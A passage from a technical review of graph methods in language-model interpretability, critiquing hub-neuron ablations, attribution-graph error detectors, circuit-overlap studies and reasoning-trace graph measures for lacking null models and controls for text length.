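| Text length and average correlation | 2 | Overall coupling and length are enough |
| Each neuron's strength | 768 | The finer pattern of correlations adds little |
| Products of each pair of neurons' average activity | 589,824 | The size of the input matters more than correlation |

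The second row is the fairest comparison with the activity probe because both inputs are the same size. If the full matrix still did much better than all three, the pattern of correlations would contain additional information. A test of whether topology in the strict sense predicts perplexity should also use inputs that don't identify individual neurons, such as clustering or modularity, each measured against strength-preserving random matrices.

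These controls also matter for hallucination detection, a proposed safety application. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe for this that was up to 9.7% more accurate than probes that use activations. They tested it on questions joined to prewritten true or false answers, so it learned to recognise false statements, not necessarily a model's own errors.

### Disabling hub neurons

Zheng and colleagues also ran an experiment that a null model could not replace. They found that nearly 40 of the 50 neurons with the highest degree in a model's average graph were hubs in every text. They then set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer to zero in five Qwen2.5 models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

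Disabling random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Disabling the most active neurons lowered it by at least 20%, and disabling the hubs lowered it by 45% to 70%, depending on the model. High activity therefore does not fully explain the hubs' importance to the model.

Disabling a neuron removes its activity along with its edges, so the experiment does not show that the model relies on the hubs' connections. Hu's rotation of the embeddings came closer to testing edges, since it removed most of them and kept every node. A few neurons in language models also have extreme values on almost every token, and setting such a neuron to zero disturbs all the later layers. A stricter experiment would hold each hub at its average value instead of zero, and compare the hubs with other neurons that have the same average activity and variance and equally large outgoing weights.

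### Attention graphs compared with brain networks

The last case compares models with brains. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, analysed 62,480 attention heads from 151 language, vision and multimodal models. For each head they built a graph whose nodes are positions in the input and whose edges are the attention between them. They computed this attention from the head's weights and a vector for each position, without real text or images. They described each graph by five numbers: clustering, modularity, the spread of degrees, path length and efficiency. They used the same five numbers to describe seven brain networks, which are graphs of correlated regions from the scans of 1,042 people. They defined *alignment* as the cosine similarity between the two descriptions.

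Chen and colleagues tested the alignment between brain networks and attention heads against three null models, generating 1,000 random versions of each brain network for each null model. The first null model keeps the network's density and weights, the second also approximately keeps its degrees, and the third keeps them exactly. In every category of model, the real brain networks were significantly more similar to the attention heads than the random versions were. The alignment therefore does not come only from the brain networks' density or degrees.

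All three null models rewire a correlation graph, so their clustering is too low. An attention head with high clustering would resemble the real brain network more than the rewired versions of that network, even if the brain's correlations had no special organisation. Covariance-matched matrices would be a better baseline for the brain network.

The significance test also leaves the attention graphs unchanged. In a separate check, Chen and colleagues rescaled each head's five numbers against random graphs with the same size, density and weights. This corrects only for those properties and does not test whether training produced the alignment. Attention that simply fades with distance would give a highly clustered graph, as connecting nearby sensors does.

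Many recent models do not store a separate vector for each position, so Chen and colleagues borrowed these vectors from other models. In the Qwen models they checked, replacing the borrowed vectors with shuffled or random ones hardly changed the alignment. They conclude that the learned weights produce the alignment, but the result would look the same if almost any weights did. An untrained baseline is therefore especially important, because randomly initialised models would distinguish the two explanations.

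Alignment is also a coarse measure. Clustering, path length and efficiency are strongly correlated across the heads, and two dimensions capture 96% of the variation in alignment with the seven brain networks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that two networks can match on all five numbers and still perform completely different computations. Among 30 vision models, alignment did not correlate significantly with image-classification accuracy (r = 0.27, p = 0.16), though they note that a sample this small could easily miss a real relationship.

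## Attribution graphs and circuits

An attribution graph estimates how much one unit influences another on a particular prompt, whereas a similarity graph shows which units behave alike. Researchers use the shape of attribution graphs to look for errors in a model's reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) also uses it to find written reasoning that doesn't match the internal computation. Much of the shape comes from how researchers build the graph. The nodes also need checking, because they usually come from a second trained network.

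### How researchers build the graph

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so most attribution graphs use features as nodes instead. Researchers find the features by training a small network, called a dictionary, on the model's activity. A *sparse autoencoder* rebuilds each activity vector from a few directions in a very large set. A *transcoder* imitates an MLP block, the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately, and can therefore replace it. For *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active on any token.

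The graph for one prompt then takes four steps:

1. Run the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, and add an error node for whatever each transcoder fails to reproduce.
2. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on this prompt, which makes the influence of one feature on another linear.
3. Give each edge a weight equal to the source feature's activation multiplied by the effect of one unit of that activation on the target.
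4. Keep the features and edges with the most influence on the model's likely next tokens.

If a feature has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to a later feature's input, the edge between them has a weight of 0.6. The effect per unit depends on how well the vector the source writes, after passing through the frozen model, matches the vector the target reads. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a feature's total input is exactly the sum of its incoming edge weights, but this holds only while the attention patterns stay frozen. In the real model, changing a feature could also change the attention patterns, so the weights are estimates of its true influence.

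The limits in the last step vary between papers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) considers only the 7,500 most influential features. Zhao and colleagues consider at most 4,096, then keep the nodes and edges that account for 80% of the total influence on the output.

### Structure that comes from the method

The order of a network's layers rules out many possible attribution graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, draws edges to a feature only from features in earlier layers. The same restriction holds in language models, so the graph has no cycles, and in a 32-layer model a path from an input token to an output has at most 33 edges. Random graphs that ignored layer order would contain cycles and longer paths.

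The model's confidence also affects the number of nodes. Zhao and colleagues trace influence back from the most likely next tokens, adding tokens until they cover 95% of the probability or there are ten of them. A graph may therefore have one output node for a confident prediction and ten for an uncertain one.

Pruning a graph to a fixed share of total influence makes its size depend on how evenly influence is spread across features. For example, if each feature has 1% less influence than the one ranked above it, keeping 80% of the total takes 161 features, but if each has 0.5% less, it takes 322. Pruning also removes anything that has little effect on the output, so the remaining edges will tend to converge on the output whatever the model is doing.

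Longer texts have more active features. With 128 active features per layer and 32 layers, each token can contribute 4,096, which is also Zhao and colleagues' limit for the whole graph. A 100-token text can have 409,600 active features, of which at most 1% enter the graph.

Some units are active on almost every prompt and may look like hubs in every graph. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found 17 components of Llama-3.2-3B that were in its circuits for all six tasks they studied. One is an attention head that sends 7.9 times as much attention to the token marking the start of the text as to the prompt. Researchers should check a node's degree on unrelated prompts before calling it a hub for a particular task.

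### Testing the features

Researchers often use a language model to label features, then score each label by how well a model can use it to predict where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on the model under study having learned anything in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, the weights in each matrix had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Another was the model before training.

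The study scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in small models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

A random network treats the same token consistently, which probably explains the result. For example, an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "dog", and the label "the word dog" then predicts its activity well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens, and found that the spread increased in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Training therefore produces more abstract features, but the usual score does not detect the difference.

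In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. The table gives their main comparison.

| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in activity explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
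| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline that comes closest to full training is only partly random, so these results may be less damaging than they look. Its feature directions start random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. This allows each direction a learned component of up to 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so training can align a feature with a concept about 30 times better than chance.

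When the directions were completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so those two measures separate learned directions from random ones. The score for identifying concepts did not separate them, since at one setting the fixed and fully trained versions both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

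Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Zhao and colleagues' transcoders also use the TopK rule, but Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders or claim that their numbers apply to them. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of their use.

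Researchers can also avoid the dictionary by tracing circuits through individual MLP neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's ability to match verbs to their subjects, so these circuits are about as small as ones built from features. Using neurons removes the error nodes and any doubt about the dictionary, but claims about the graph's shape still need a null model.

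### Detecting reasoning errors

Zhao and colleagues tested whether an attribution graph can reveal a mistake in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B solved Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. For each step, the researchers built a graph at the last token, summarised it as a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on these lists to recognise incorrect steps. The score in the table, AUROC, is the percentage of the time the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing gives 50.

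| Dataset | Incorrect steps | Best baseline | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 58.8 | 75.9 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.5 | 92.5 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.6 | 70.2 |

The baselines used the model's output probabilities or internal activity. The graph classifier beat all of them on every dataset, so the graphs contain useful information about errors. But even on arithmetic, the classifier would be hard to use as an alarm. Catching 95% of the errors meant flagging 37% of the correct steps, and because errors are rare, only about 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

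Zhao and colleagues removed one family of features at a time and retrained the classifier on the arithmetic data to find out what it relied on.

| Features removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5 |
| Topology: density, centrality, path lengths, edge weights | 90.9 |
| Global: node counts, output probability and entropy | 89.6 |
| Nodes: activation, influence, active features per layer | 88.3 |

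Without the family of topology features, the classifier kept 96% of its margin over chance. The 1.6 points it lost may not reflect topology in the strict sense, since this family includes the number of edges and their total weight. But the families overlap, so removing one understates what it could do alone. For example, after the global family is removed, the graph's size can still be computed by adding up the counts of active features in each layer.

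Zhao and colleagues list total active features among the measures that best separate correct from incorrect steps. That total could be little more than a measure of text length, since each token adds its own active features. Length could predict errors because longer problems are harder. The model got 95% of arithmetic problems right with three operators and 53% with ten. Length could also predict errors because Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first error, so an incorrect step is always the last one in its chain.

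The classifier kept its advantage when expressions with five, seven and ten operators were tested separately, so the number of operators doesn't explain the whole result. But steps within each level still differ in kind and in their position in the chain. In GSM8K, an introductory phrase such as "let's solve this" counts as a correct step. If 40% of correct steps contained no calculation and every incorrect step did, a classifier that recognised only this difference would score 70. Simple probes of the model's activity might be expected to pick up the same cue, but they scored only 53 to 56, so either the cue or the probes were weak.

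Another comparison by Zhao and colleagues gives a stronger reason for caution. They also built each graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step in question. These graphs scored 86.0 on arithmetic and 70.3 on GSM8K, compared with 92.5 and 70.2 for graphs built after the step. A graph from before the step can't record a faulty calculation within it. It could reflect a mistake the model was already about to make, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but it could equally reflect the difficulty of the problem or the amount of text so far.

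A classifier trained on one dataset usually did badly on the others. One trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on GSM8K, and one trained on Boolean expressions scored 44.4, which is worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. The scores would also drop if the classifier had learned the typical length and format of errors in each dataset.

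In two further examples, changing a single feature corrected the model's answer. In one, the model had started to solve (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)) by multiplying 7 by 14. Turning off a feature associated with multiplication made it add 7 to 14 first and reach the right answer, 147. This is evidence that the feature affected the error, but it does not test the graph's topology. Turning off other, equally active features for comparison would make the evidence stronger.

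### Retrieval failures

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on graph shape. It studies a system that retrieves documents for a language model to use in its answer. For each of three question sets, it compares the attribution graphs of 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B, grouping features by token position. The graphs of correct answers were denser, with longer paths and more edges per node. They also had fewer disconnected triads (three nodes with no edges among them), more triads in which two nodes point to the third, and a lower maximum PageRank, a measure of how much influence collects at a single node.

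Guo and colleagues describe the correct graphs as deep, structured and evenly distributed, but all six differences could occur simply because those graphs have more nodes and edges. Average degree is density times twice the number of other nodes. If edges are placed at random, 91% of triads are disconnected when 3% of pairs have an edge, and 88% are disconnected when 4% do. PageRank scores add up to 1, so the average falls as nodes are added, and the maximum tends to fall too. Comparing each graph with random graphs that have the same number of nodes and edges in each layer would show whether anything else differs.

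The study balanced the numbers of correct and wrong answers and gave every question a context of fixed size. It did not match correct and wrong answers on the length of the written reasoning, the number of nodes or the difficulty of the questions. The detector was a neural network that takes the graph as input, with each node labelled as part of the question, the context or the answer. It adds up information over all nodes, so it can in effect measure the length of the answer.

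The detector was on average 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was right. That comparison favours the detector, which had 500 labelled examples for training and validation while the model had none. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the same examples, with only answer length and confidence as inputs.

Guo and colleagues also changed how the model distributes its attention. In early layers, they strengthened attention among the words of the question and weakened attention to the retrieved documents; in later layers, they strengthened the link between question and answer. On questions with both helpful and distracting documents, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. They had found the attention pattern in these same 667 questions, so the improvement needs testing on new ones. The improvement supports their account of which parts of the text the model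 neglects, and it doesn't depend on the graph measures.

### Different circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits with different edges implement different mechanisms. It used a copying task, in which a model is given a random sequence of words followed by the start of the same sequence, and has to supply the next word. Four versions of the task each used words from a different frequency band, from rare to common, and a fifth used a natural mixture. The ACDC algorithm removed edges between attention heads and MLP blocks if those edges had little effect on the output. Three runs for each version in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

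Every circuit outperformed 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. This test is easy to pass because randomly chosen edges seldom form a complete route through the model. In Pythia-1.4B, where the circuits keep 2.8% of all edges, a random circuit would contain any given three-edge route about once in 46,000 tries. Random circuits that also matched each component's degree and the number of edges between each pair of layers would be harder to beat.

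The next table shows how much the circuits overlap, measured as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The last column is the approximate overlap between two random circuits of the same density.

| Model | Edges kept | Same band | Different bands | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
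| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

Repeated runs on the same band are a more informative baseline than random circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band share well under half of their combined edges, so an overlap of 0.366 between bands is little evidence that the mechanisms differ. The band still has a small effect on which edges ACDC keeps, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero in all five models.

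To test whether this effect matters, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the edges shared by all five versions and added the edges found in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73.3 on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1.0. The edges matter for copying, but they help with every band almost equally. The extra gain on the edges' own band was small in every model, and it was no longer significant when the researchers replaced the disabled edges' signals with average values.

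The tests could miss a specialisation smaller than about one to three percentage points, or one inside individual components. But they can detect a real difference. In small transformers trained to switch between two rules, the same procedure found different circuits with different functions.

Model size accounted for 92.3% of the variance in measures of the circuits' performance, and word frequency for 3.4%, mostly because the smallest model performed poorly on rare words. Pooling models can therefore create false relationships. The share of edges common to all five versions had a correlation of 0.96 with circuit size across all models, but the correlations within individual models averaged 0.01. A null model for such a correlation should shuffle values only within each model.

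### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani studied whether a circuit is the same for every example of a task, and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks. They used six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest estimated influence. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes kept in at least half of the examples.

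Consistency was measured as the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity was measured by disabling the task's own circuit, then each of the other tasks' circuits, and comparing the losses in accuracy. Both were measured using two methods of estimating influence, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Nodes | Method | Consistency (median) | Extra loss from own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
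| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components are consistent across examples but barely specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but vary greatly between examples. Neuron circuits are still more consistent than chance would predict. If each example's circuit were a random 10% of neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples, so consistency would be about zero. Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them.

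The choice of control changes the conclusion about whole components. Disabling a task's EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by an extra 56% of the model's original accuracy, on average, compared with disabling random components, but by only an extra 0.7 points compared with disabling another task's circuit. The circuit contains important components, but most of them are important for other tasks too. Another task's circuit is therefore a better control for any claim that a circuit is specific to one behaviour.

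The random sets were supposed to match the circuits in size and component type, but in some models this can't have been possible. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks. Its EAP-IG circuits have about 20 components, over 90% of which are MLP blocks, so too few remain outside the circuit to form a matching set. A control with more attention heads would probably do less damage, whatever the circuit's role.

The overlap between circuits needs a baseline too. On average, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, by the same measure that Bayat Makou and colleagues use. Two random sets of 20 blocks out of 26 would have an overlap of about 0.62, so the 0.56 alone is not evidence of shared machinery. The circuit also depends on the method used to find it. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an overlap of only 0.23.

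### Baselines for attribution graphs

Different claims about circuits and attribution graphs need different baselines.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | Number and type of components in each layer | Whether the chosen components matter more than others |
| Weights shuffled between permitted layers | Layer order, set of weights and pruning rule | Whether the pattern of influence is unusual |
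| Same text through a random model | Architecture, text and method | Whether training produced the structure |
| Shuffled labels | All the graphs | Whether the graphs predict the labels |
| Simple classifier | Size, length and confidence | Whether the graph's shape adds information |

When the nodes are neurons, features or attention heads, a random circuit can have the same number of nodes in each layer as the original circuit. Each layer has only one MLP block, so matching a circuit of MLP blocks by layer would select the same blocks again. For these circuits, the best available control is the circuits for other tasks.

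For graph measures, layer-constrained swaps work on a pruned graph, but they don't account for the effect of pruning. Before pruning, the graph is almost fully connected, so few swaps are possible. A researcher can instead shuffle the weights each target feature receives from each earlier layer, using only sources that can reach it, and then prune as before. This keeps the target's total input the same, as the linear model requires. It doesn't preserve each source's total influence, so a researcher who wants to rule out a few powerful sources as the explanation needs a strength-preserving method such as annealing.

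The third baseline runs the original text through a model with random weights, using a dictionary trained on that random model's activity. The text should include the trained model's written reasoning, since the random model can't produce its own. If the resulting graphs still separate correct from incorrect steps, the signal comes from the text. Similar checks on image models had already shown that some maps of which pixels matter keep their structure even when the whole network is random. *Playing the network backward* (2026) confirmed this by randomising networks one layer at a time.

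Shuffling the correct and incorrect labels and retraining the classifier should bring its AUROC down to about 50. If it doesn't, information is leaking from the training data into the test. But an ordinary shuffle breaks the link between errors and text length, so it can't rule out length as the explanation. Shuffling labels only among steps with similar length, position and confidence preserves that link. The classifier can still use length to score above 50, and its score with the original labels has to beat that higher figure.

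The simple classifier needs no new graphs, because Zhao and colleagues' data already include node counts, output probability and entropy, and the length and position of each step can be taken from the text. If these features alone gave an AUROC close to 92.5 on arithmetic, the graph's topology would add little predictive information.

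## Graphs traced by a model's reasoning steps

An attribution graph covers the computation behind a single prediction. To follow a model through a whole written answer, researchers treat its reasoning steps as a walk from one internal state to another. Text length may explain part of what error detectors find in attribution graphs. It is a bigger problem for these walks, because each extra step is another chance to return to a state already visited.

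### From hidden states to a walk

Minegishi and colleagues build on *Understanding Reasoning Ability of Language Models From the Perspective of Reasoning Paths Aggregation* (2024), which averaged a model's hidden states over all the reasoning so far, grouped similar averages into nodes, and treated each written solution as a random walk among those nodes. They instead average the hidden states within each step, group these averages into 200 clusters, and link the clusters in the order the model visits them.

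Minegishi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning model's graphs had about five cycles per sample, where a cycle is a return to an earlier cluster after a visit to another one. Harder questions and larger models also produced more cycles. The reasoning model's graphs had a small-world index about six times as high as the base model's. They also had larger diameters (the diameter is the longest of the shortest paths between nodes), which Minegishi and colleagues interpret as a sign that reasoning models explore more broadly.

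Their example shows how closely cycles are tied to trace length. The question is how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. The base model writes five lines and gives the wrong answer, six hours. The reasoning model writes the same first four lines, adds "Wait, let me verify", redoes three calculations and gives the correct answer, five hours. If the repeated calculations fall into the same clusters as before, the first trace has five steps and no cycle, while the second has nine steps and returns to three clusters, all during the added steps.

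### Revisits by chance

In their conference poster, Minegishi and colleagues report the cycles and diameters without adjusting for the number of steps. The table illustrates the effect of length alone by assuming that each step falls into one of the 200 clusters at random, although no model reasons this way.

| Steps | Chance of at least one revisit | Average number of revisits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.05 |
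| 20 | 63% | 0.9 |
| 60 | over 99.9% | 8.1 |

Excluding immediate repeats, which do not count as cycles, lowers the first two chances to about 3% and 58%. A trace of 47 random steps would average five revisits, so five per sample is not evidence of organisation unless we know how long the traces were. The same applies to the comparisons between easy and hard questions and between small and large models.

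The number of clusters matters as much as the number of steps. With 2,000 clusters instead of 200, the chance of a revisit in 20 random steps falls from 63% to 9%.

Chance could be a less convincing explanation depending on how cycles are counted. In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) recomputed the same graph measures on other traces and described the loop count as returns to the first repeated node. On that definition, 60 random steps would average only about 1.2 loops, far fewer than five. But real clusters are unequal in size. If a tenth of all steps fell into one cluster, such as short phrases like "Wait", a 60-step trace would visit it six times on average, even without any tendency to go back to earlier work.

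The length of a trace also affects the diameter of its graph. A walk that never returns to a cluster has a diameter equal to its number of moves, which is 4 for a 5-step trace and 19 for a 20-step trace. Revisits eventually create shortcuts, but over a wide range of lengths, longer traces will have both more cycles and larger diameters.

### A small-world baseline that does not fit

The small-world index is supposed to correct for a graph's size. To calculate it, Minegishi and colleagues use the Erdős–Rényi formulas K/(N − 1) for clustering and ln N/ln K for path length, which describe graphs whose edges are placed independently. By contrast, a single walk always produces a connected graph, usually with few edges. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with an average degree of 2, about 14% of nodes would have no edges.

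The path formula is meant for graphs with a much higher average degree. A walk that visits ten clusters once each has nine edges. Counting both ends of each edge gives an average degree (K) of 1.8 and a baseline path length of 3.9. Counting only outgoing edges gives K = 0.9, and the formula then gives a path length of −22.

Two invented traces show how the index changes with length. The short one has 11 steps and visits ten clusters. Partway through, it leaves a cluster, visits two others and comes straight back, forming one triangle. The long trace repeats this pattern six times, using new clusters each time. The calculations ignore the direction of the edges and count path length in steps.

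| | 11 steps | 66 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Clustering expected by the formula | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Average path length | 3.0 | 16.6 |
| Path length expected by the formula | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Small-world index | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The two traces have the same local pattern and clustering, but the long one's index is 1.7 times as high. The clustering ratio rises sixfold, but the longer paths offset much of that increase. In real traces, the paths might lengthen less because some revisits connect distant parts of the walk.

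Traces without triangles distort the comparison further, because their clustering is zero and so their index is too. The reading-speed example has a cycle of four clusters but no triangle, so it would score zero despite the model's checking. If most of the base model's traces are too short to contain a triangle, a sixfold difference in the average index could largely reflect how many traces contain one.

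The index also mixes units. Minegishi and colleagues define the distance between two nodes as the Euclidean distance between their cluster centres. Tan and colleagues follow the same definitions, find the routes with the smallest total distance, and divide the average length of these routes by ln N/ln K, which is measured in steps. Doubling every activation would therefore halve the index without changing any edges.

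This mismatch probably did not create the main result. The reasoning models had higher clustering and longer paths, and longer paths lower the index, so the increase must come from the clustering or from the baseline. The mismatch is more likely to distort the diameter, which is measured in the same activation units and has no baseline. If each dimension varies equally, a model with four times as many dimensions has distances twice as large. This could account for part of the reported growth in diameter from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Counting steps instead of measuring distances would remove the problem.

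### Comparisons that account for length

The easiest control is to cut both models' traces to the same number of steps. This tests whether a reasoning model returns to old clusters at a higher rate, not just more often in total. But a model may do most of its checking late, so the cut can remove it. Cutting the nine-step reading example to five steps leaves "Wait, let me verify" as the last line, with no cycle. Sampling stretches of equal length from anywhere in the traces avoids this bias. A researcher could also plot the number of distinct clusters against the number of steps taken. A lower curve for the reasoning model would mean it revisits clusters more at every length.

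Shuffling the order of the steps keeps the length of each trace and the number of visits to each cluster. It therefore keeps the number of revisits too, apart from those that become immediate repeats, so it can test the order of the steps but not whether there are too many revisits. The nine-step example repeats three calculations in their original sequence and so uses only six different moves between clusters, while random orderings of the same steps use 7.2 on average. Over many traces, finding fewer different moves than in the shuffled versions would be evidence that the model retraces its earlier work.

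But the shuffled null is fairly easy to reject, because neighbouring steps usually concern the same part of a problem. Their hidden states therefore tend to be similar even if the model never goes back to check anything. A random walk with the same transition frequencies preserves this similarity. The researcher estimates how often the model moves from each cluster to every other cluster, then generates walks of the same length as the real traces. If the real traces contain more cycles than the simulated walks, the extra cycles depend on more than the current step.

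The transition frequencies for the simulated walks could come from the model's other answers to the same question. They must not come only from the trace under test, because the graph consists of that trace's transitions, and a null model that kept all of them would return the same graph. Pooling answers to different questions would mix their topics and probably make returns to earlier clusters too rare in the simulated walks. With 200 clusters, there are 39,800 possible moves between different clusters, so estimating the frequencies requires many answers.

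This null also hides some findings that a researcher may care about. Suppose training makes a model move from "Wait" to an earlier calculation more often. The simulated walks will reproduce the resulting cycles, so the cycle count will look ordinary. Comparing the model's transition frequencies before and after training will show the change.

Clustering each model's steps separately creates another difference between the models' graphs. If the reasoning model writes about more varied content, each of its 200 clusters must cover a wider range of steps, so a return to the same cluster is weaker evidence of a return to similar content. Fitting one set of clusters to equal numbers of steps from both models puts them on a common scale. If training has shifted all the activations, the clusters may still divide by model instead of by content, so the researcher should check that both models use most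 of the clusters.

None of these controls separates the effect of the text from that of the model's internal processing. To do that, a researcher could give the reasoning model's written traces to the base model as input and build a graph from the base model's hidden states. If that graph had the same cycles, they would come from the text rather than anything particular to the reasoning model's internals.

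### Later studies of reasoning graphs

Some of these controls appear in later work. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the original study, clustered the steps of four models together: a base model, one trained by reinforcement learning (RL), one trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's reasoning, and one trained by both methods. It used a separate embedding model to convert each sentence into a vector, because the four models' own hidden states would place their graphs in different spaces. This makes the graphs comparable, but they now describe only the text.

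For each problem, Matsutani and colleagues merged 256 answers per model into one graph with up to 2,000 clusters. They ranked the clusters by visits, degree and betweenness, and measured how steeply each quantity fell from the top of the ranking. RL made the decline about 2.5 times as steep, and SFT made it about a third as steep. The pattern held with 1,000 or 3,000 clusters, with another distance measure and with another embedding model. It also held for degree and betweenness when they kept only each cluster's 10 or 20 shortest edges.

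These checks make it unlikely that one arbitrary setting produced the result, but none of them equalises the amount of text across models. A model that writes more sentences will reach more of the rare clusters, which flattens the ranking. Drawing the same number of sentences from each model before building the graphs would show how much of the difference remains.

The same study found more cyclic groups of four nodes after both kinds of training, in graphs that combined all the problems in a dataset. Such a graph has at most 2,000 nodes, but each extra sentence can add an edge, so more text tends to make it denser. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, raising the density from 0.05 to 0.10 makes fully linked groups of four about nine times as common relative to simple chains. The trained models also had similar proportions of cyclic groups despite large differences in accuracy, so Matsutani and colleagues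 concluded that local structure cannot fully explain performance.

Tan and colleagues tested whether graph measures indicate good reasoning by scoring how well the steps in eight models' solutions to competition maths problems matched those in solutions by human experts. The measures from the original study, including loops, diameter and small-world index, explained 6.4% of the variation in these scores on average, or 3.2% after adjustment for the number of measures. A larger set of features from persistent homology explained 23.6%, or 11.2% after adjustment. They built the graphs from sentence embeddings, so the graph measures' weak result is evidence against using them to judge quality in text, but it does not test them on hidden states.

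*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison with length that the earlier work lacked. Banfi and colleagues connected steps by logical dependency instead of by order, and used the resulting graphs to predict whether a model's answer to a graduate-level science question was correct. A classifier given only the node and edge counts, the density and the degrees did worse than one based on length alone.

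A neural network that took the whole graph as input was more accurate than the length baseline, scoring 64.8% to 70.5% for three models, compared with 57.6% to 65.9%. The improvement may not come from structure alone. Another language model read the steps to decide which ones depended on each other and how strongly, so the edges can carry information about the steps' content.

### When length is the finding

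There is a good argument against controlling for length at all. Training a model to reason is partly meant to make it write more, check its work and return to earlier steps. Length is then a result of the training, so matching traces on length removes part of the training's effect, just as adjusting for density can remove part of the effect of multiple sclerosis on brain networks. On this view, reasoning models' more frequent revisiting of states per answer is a real difference that no null model can explain away.

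The argument supports the raw cycle count as a description of what training does, but not the stronger claim that the walk has a special shape, because a longer walk with the same step-to-step behavior would also have more cycles. Both the total number of revisits and the number at equal length are worth reporting. The reading-speed example makes a higher rate at equal length plausible, since the model repeats its calculations. The small-world result is less secure because its baseline changes with length.

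*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) examined whether extra revisiting was associated with better answers, using 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models on maths and science questions. It compared traces only within the same question, so that difficult questions could not create a false link between length and errors. For most models, shorter traces and those with a smaller share of checking were more often correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in maths, where more checking was associated with higher accuracy.

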